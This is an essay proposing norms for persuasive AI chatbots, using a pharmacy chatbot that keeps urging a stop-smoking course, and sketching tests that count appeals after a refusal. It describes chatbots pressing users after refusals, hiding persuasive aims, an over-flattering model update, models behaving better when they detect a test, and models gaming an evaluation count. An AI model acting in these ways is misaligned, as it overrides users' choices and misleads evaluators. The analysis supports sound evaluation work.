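On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not act as though the user had already made a choice that it only expects them to make later.

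That distinction is useful in the pharmacy case. The man may well wish in ten years that he had taken the course, and the chatbot can tell him so, but his probable future regret doesn't count as consent.

### What the rules leave open

The table lists the passages that bear most directly on persistence and length.

| Source | Guidance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Voice concerns, then respect the user's wishes | Whether Claude may raise the concern again later |
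| Askell and colleagues | Be engaging only as a trusted friend is | How often a friend should repeat unwelcome advice |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Push back politely and respect the final decision | Whether "Not now" is a final decision |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Minimise side effects, including the time and money that generating text may take | How much text is too much |
| Mowshowitz, quoting the October 2026 rules | Raise considerations and help the user reflect | How many considerations, and how many times |

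The guidance on side effects is the most relevant to limited attention, because it treats writing itself as a possible burden on the user. In October 2025 it was a root-level principle, which neither operators nor users could override. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since moved it to the user level, where operators and users can explicitly override it.

OpenAI has also directly changed how some of its models write. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and a May 2026 update that produced fewer overly long replies. But OpenAI presented these as improvements in tone and style, and a model that is brief by default may still write at length when an operator tells it to.

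More specific norms could fill these gaps, provided that outsiders can check whether a chatbot follows them.

### Disclose any persuasive aim

A chatbot that is trying to get someone to do something should say so before it starts. Telling people a campaign chatbot's actual purpose roughly halved its effect. Labelling a chatbot as an AI isn't enough, since such labels made no significant difference to how much messages persuaded people. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 draft, similarly suggests that a model should say when it is being persuasive and otherwise lean towards helping people decide.

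The pharmacy's chatbot could write, "The pharmacy has asked me to tell smokers about a free course." The man would then know that the suggestion came from the pharmacy. The sentence takes about three seconds to read and doesn't reveal the pharmacy's other instructions, which may be confidential for good reasons.

Operators would lose sales this way, and sometimes goodwill, as the campaign did. Listeners might also be worse off if the disclosure made them dismiss good advice. A smoker who hears that the pharmacy wants him to attend a course may suspect that it earns money if he does. If the pharmacy earns nothing from it, the chatbot should say that too.

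An auditor could check compliance by comparing the operator's instructions with what users see. Outsiders without access to the instructions could ask the chatbot whether it has been trying to get them to do anything, but a chatbot instructed to hide its aim might say no. So regulators would probably need the power to see the instructions.

### Let a refusal stand

When someone declines, the chatbot should not raise the matter again unless it has new information or the person faces a serious risk. No experiment has yet measured how repeated appeals affect people who have refused. The best support for this rule is that the law has long let people make one refusal cover later requests, and that every further appeal takes attention from someone who has said they don't want to give it.

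Both exceptions need narrow definitions, or the rule will have little effect. Each of the pharmacy chatbot's replies contained something the man had not yet read, and a language model can always find another fact. "New" should therefore mean that something has changed since the refusal, or that the person has said something that shows they are mistaken. If the man had written that he couldn't afford the course, the chatbot should have told him once, in one sentence, that it was free.

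Smoking is also a serious risk, so an exception for every serious risk would permit all four replies. The exception should cover dangers that are immediate or that the person may not know about. The man knows that smoking is bad for him, but he may not know that a new painkiller interferes with his tablets.

A chatbot should respect a refusal in later conversations too. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new rules include guidance on how a model should use memories of earlier conversations to understand what people want, and remembering a refusal would be a simple way to apply it. But Mowshowitz notes that the model should not overgeneralise from a user's history, and "No thanks" to a course in March is weak evidence about a different treatment in November. A reasonable default would be not to mention the same offer for a year unless the user raises it.

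If a chatbot doesn't ask again after a refusal, people who would have agreed the second time and been glad of it will miss out, since some refusals are just reflexes. The chatbot can reduce this loss if, in the same reply that accepts the refusal, it tells the user how to find the offer later. An observer can easily check whether a chatbot follows this rule by counting what it writes after a refusal.

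### Write no more than the person can weigh

When a chatbot raises something the user did not ask about, it should give its one or two best reasons and stop. Fifty words take 12 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. A listener can't examine 37 claims during a short conversation. The main reason to think that length matters is the experiment that limited AI to human speed and message length, although it changed both at once.

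The limit should apply only to unrequested persuasion. A woman who asks for a full comparison of two mortgages should get one, even if it runs to 2,000 words. A check on the limit should count the words and fact-checkable claims in passages that argue for something the user has not asked about. Comparing the length of the chatbot's messages with the user's would be a poor check, since a six-word question can deserve a long answer.

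Operators could evade a limit on the number of claims in each reply by spreading the same case over ten replies, so the limit has to cover the whole conversation. Even then, a chatbot restricted to two claims will tend to choose the two most persuasive, and both may be misleading.

### State only what is accurate

Costello and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could promote conspiracy theories. Telling the models to be truthful made them much less able to do this, and later corrections reversed the effect on people the models had persuaded.

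This is encouraging because a developer or operator can easily add an instruction to be truthful, without retraining the model or slowing it down. The instruction probably worked because a model arguing for a false theory soon runs out of true things to say in its favour. The corrections also worked, but they offer less protection in ordinary life, where someone who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory has little reason to seek out a correction.

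Truthfulness will restrain a chatbot less when many true facts favor what it is promoting. For example, an extended warranty covers accidents, and a sponsored novel may have a gripping plot.

A chatbot that states only what it can support will also sometimes leave out useful facts that are true but hard to confirm, or qualify its advice so heavily that it is tiring to read. It should be able to make an uncertain claim and say briefly how uncertain it is.

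Fact-checkers can measure accuracy without checking whole conversations. If they check three claims from each of 100 conversations, at two minutes per claim, the work takes ten hours. Finding 15 false claims among the 300 would suggest a true error rate of roughly 3% to 8%. That is precise enough to detect a chatbot whose accuracy has fallen sharply, as GPT-4o's did when researchers pushed it to fill its answers with information.

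### Give the strongest opposing case

A chatbot that recommends something should include the strongest reason against it, because people who hear only one side often fail to allow for what is missing and rarely ask for the other side. The reason should be one that could change the person's decision. If the chatbot recommends a stop-smoking course, it should mention that the course takes two evenings a week for six weeks, which might decide the matter for a man who works night shifts, rather than that some people prefer to quit on their own.

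This norm conflicts with the limit on length, and giving both sides equal space can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. One sentence that states the strongest objection and honestly indicates how strong it is would usually be enough. If a patient asks whether to have a routine vaccination, the chatbot should mention a rare side effect and how rare it is, without inventing a serious controversy.

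To check this, evaluators could ask people who declined an offer what their main reason was, then see whether the chatbot mentions that reason to new customers. This is better than having the model judge whether its own summary was fair. It also stops operators from so easily satisfying the rule with a trivial drawback, such as a choice of only three colours.

### Make no appeal when the person leaves

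The experiments on farewells show that one sentence can delay people who have decided to go, so a chatbot should simply say goodbye when a user does. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2025, when it added root-level guidance called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The following March, it reduced the teasers, which closely resemble the companion's "one more thing".

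This norm has almost no downside for users, except when someone is leaving without noticing that a form is unsent or a payment has failed. The chatbot should then state the problem directly ("Your prescription isn't confirmed yet") so that the user can decide whether to stay. Hinting that something important remains would serve the user worse and keep them longer. Sending the chatbot scripted goodbyes at different points in a conversation is enough to check compliance.

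### Suggest a pause before a costly decision

Much of AI's effect on opinions fades within weeks, and legal waiting periods are based on the similar idea that people judge better once the seller has gone. Before someone commits to a large purchase, a loan or anything else that is hard to reverse, the chatbot should tell them that they can wait and whether the offer will still be available. If waiting would be expensive or dangerous, it should tell them that instead.

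A suggestion to wait until morning would become tedious if it appeared before every purchase, and people would stop reading it. Showing it only above a certain price would miss many cases where it could help, because £200 is trivial to one customer and a month's food to another. The chatbot often has enough context to do better. If a customer mentions that she has just lost her job, for example, it has a strong reason to suggest waiting.

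An evaluator can have a simulated customer say that she is about to sign for a loan, then check whether the chatbot mentions waiting and describes the deadline truthfully. The evaluator should also have her say that she wants to think it over, then check whether the chatbot gives her time to do so. It fails this check if it suggests a pause but writes to her twice about the loan that evening.

### Four hard cases

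Suppose a man suspects that the Moon landings were faked and asks the chatbot to argue him out of it. Because he asked to be persuaded, the limit on length hardly applies, and the chatbot can keep going for hours and answer every objection. He will still get more from three arguments he can examine than from 30 he can't. The chatbot should address the best version of his theory, because refuting a weak one would leave his real reasons unanswered.

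It is harder to know what to do when a user starts by saying, "Keep going even if I tell you to stop," and an hour later tells the chatbot to stop. He thought about the first instruction, but he may have thought about the second one too. The chatbot can remind him once of what he asked for and let him choose again. If he still wants to stop, it should stop. The same applies to a smoker who asks a chatbot to nag him.

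A woman tells her pharmacy's chatbot to cancel her epilepsy tablets because she hasn't had a seizure for two years. The exception for serious risk applies here because stopping suddenly can soon bring seizures back, and she may believe that two years without a seizure mean she is cured. The chatbot should tell her this in a few sentences and ask what made her decide to stop.

Suppose a patient tells a pharmacy chatbot that she plans to stop taking her tablets, and she refuses to reconsider after it warns her. A second appeal is justified if it offers something she can use. For example, if she is stopping because the tablets make her drowsy, a doctor could change the drug or lower the dose gradually. Repeating the warning after that is unlikely to tell her anything new, and it may lead her to hide her plans from the pharmacy. The chatbot should offer to connect her to a pharmacist and then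 carry out any request she is entitled to make.

The chatbot can raise the matter again if she returns a month later, because a month without tablets is a new situation. If she seems confused or suicidal, that is an emergency, and a limit designed for refusals by competent people should not apply.

A shop is entitled to use a chatbot to sell its products. Askell and colleagues compare an operator to a business that has taken on staff from an agency, whose rules of conduct take precedence over the business's instructions. A shop assistant from such an agency would recommend the shop's washing machines and need not send customers to a rival with better ones. So the duty to give the strongest opposing case should be narrower here. The chatbot can leave out competitors' products, but if a customer mentions that his credit card already covers repairs, it should tell him that he may not need the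 shop's repair plan.

Suppose the shop instructs the chatbot to offer the plan three times to every customer. A general test of legitimacy would probably allow this, because it is an ordinary sales technique with an obvious business reason. Under a specific rule about refusals, the chatbot could make the offer once and ignore the rest of the instruction. The shop would lose some sales, but it is uncertain whether it would lose much, because some customers who agree at the third offer will cancel, and others will shop elsewhere next time.

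The shop may also have the chatbot contact people who never chose to use it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. A person who receives an unexpected sales message has done even less to invite persuasion than a customer in the shop, so the chatbot should stop contacting them after one refusal.

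A student debating for fun asks the chatbot to defend the view that zoos should close, and to argue as hard as it can. When she writes "No, that's wrong," she is continuing the debate, and a chatbot that politely dropped the subject would spoil it. The chatbot can also argue only one side, since she is arguing the other. Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so arguing a position at a user's request doesn't count as lying.

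When a user debates a chatbot for fun, the chatbot should still be accurate, because she may remember a made-up figure about elephants after she has forgotten where it came from. Debates can also change people's real opinions, even when they knew beforehand that the chatbot would take the opposite side. At the end, the chatbot could spend a sentence or two on which of its arguments it had stretched. If the user says "I'm bored of this", the chatbot should end the debate, even if it is in the middle of its best point.

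### Objections to restraint

A chatbot seems justified in persisting with some true claims. Suppose it is right about 95% of the points it presses, and one more appeal persuades 10% of the people who have refused, whether or not it is right. Across 10,000 refusals, the appeal would give 950 people a true belief and 50 a false one. The other 9,000 would read it without being persuaded, which would take 150 hours in total at a minute each.

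On those figures, persistence does far more good than harm to people's beliefs, and it would be well worth 150 hours if the subject were a dangerous drug interaction. This objection is strong, and it is the reason for the exception for serious risks. It is a weaker argument for allowing persistence in general, because the operators with the most reason to pay for it are those with something to sell, and nobody has screened their claims to ensure that 95% are true. The imagined 10% is also too high if people hold their views more firmly when pressed.

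Restraint can be paternalistic too. A chatbot that keeps its answers short because it doubts that users can handle more, or tells a wealthy investor to sleep on a £300 purchase, treats adults as if they couldn't judge for themselves. Askell and colleagues warn against both paternalism and overcaution, and write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Accepting a refusal isn't paternalistic, because it takes the person's word for what they want. Limiting the length of answers and suggesting a pause are easier to criticize as paternalistic, so users should be able to switch them off with a sentence. Operators should not be able to switch them off, because an operator with something to sell would always do so.

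Shorter answers also inform less, since they leave out true claims as well as false ones. A chatbot can help by offering more detail, if it says what the detail is. When it says "I can list the side effects," a patient can decide whether to read on. If it says "There's something most patients don't know about this drug," she has to read on to find out whether the information matters to her.

The hardest objection to answer is that norms bind only developers who want to follow them. A fraudster can run a freely available model with any instructions. Even willing developers fall short of their own rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target for its models' behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's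 rules prohibited this.

Voluntary norms would therefore do little about romance scams. They could do more about pharmacies, banks and shops, which mostly buy their models from large developers and have reputations to lose. A published rule also gives journalists and regulators something definite to test.

### Counting appeals after a refusal

A test of the refusal norm could use the pharmacy example. A simulated customer asks to renew a prescription, the chatbot mentions the course, and the customer declines. She then sends six more messages, all about the prescription. An evaluator counts how many of the chatbot's replies urge her to take the course, which would be four in the original example.

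The customer should decline in her second message in some conversations and in her fifth or eighth in others, after some talk about the course. An early refusal may drop out of the model's effective memory as the conversation grows, and a late one follows a longer argument that the model may tend to continue. The wording should also vary, from "Not now" to "No, and please don't ask again."

The operator's instructions matter most. One version of them would not mention the course, another would tell the chatbot to mention it, and a third would set a target for sign-ups. If the chatbot rarely renews its appeal under the second version but often does under the third, it is following the operator's wishes over the developer's rules.

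Some test conversations should require the chatbot to speak up. In one, the customer later asks how long the course lasts, and in another she mentions a painkiller that interacts with her tablets. Without these cases, a chatbot that never volunteered anything would get a perfect score, even though it might let her come to harm.

If 300 conversations produce no renewed appeals, the true rate is probably below 1%. An evaluator comparing two chatbots would need about 435 conversations with each to reliably distinguish a rate of 5% from a rate of 10%.

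Most evaluators would use another language model to spot the appeals. A model that wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies would flag about 17% of harmless conversations with six replies each, so people should read the flagged conversations. They will also need a rule for borderline sentences such as "The course is there if you change your mind," which accepts the refusal but also advertises the course. Recording such mentions separately would avoid a long argument about them.

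The simulated customer is the test's biggest weakness. She never loses her temper, closes the window or signs up just to get her tablets, so the count measures the chatbot's behaviour but not its effect on people. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual. An evaluator who writes the operator's instructions can only guess what real pharmacies tell their chatbots.

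Developers who trained a model to do well on this count might get unwanted behaviour. The model could put all its arguments into the first mention of the course, before the customer can refuse, so the evaluator should also record the length of that message. Or it could accept her refusal graciously and then ask three unnecessary questions before renewing the prescription, so the evaluator should count how many messages she has to send before she gets her tablets.
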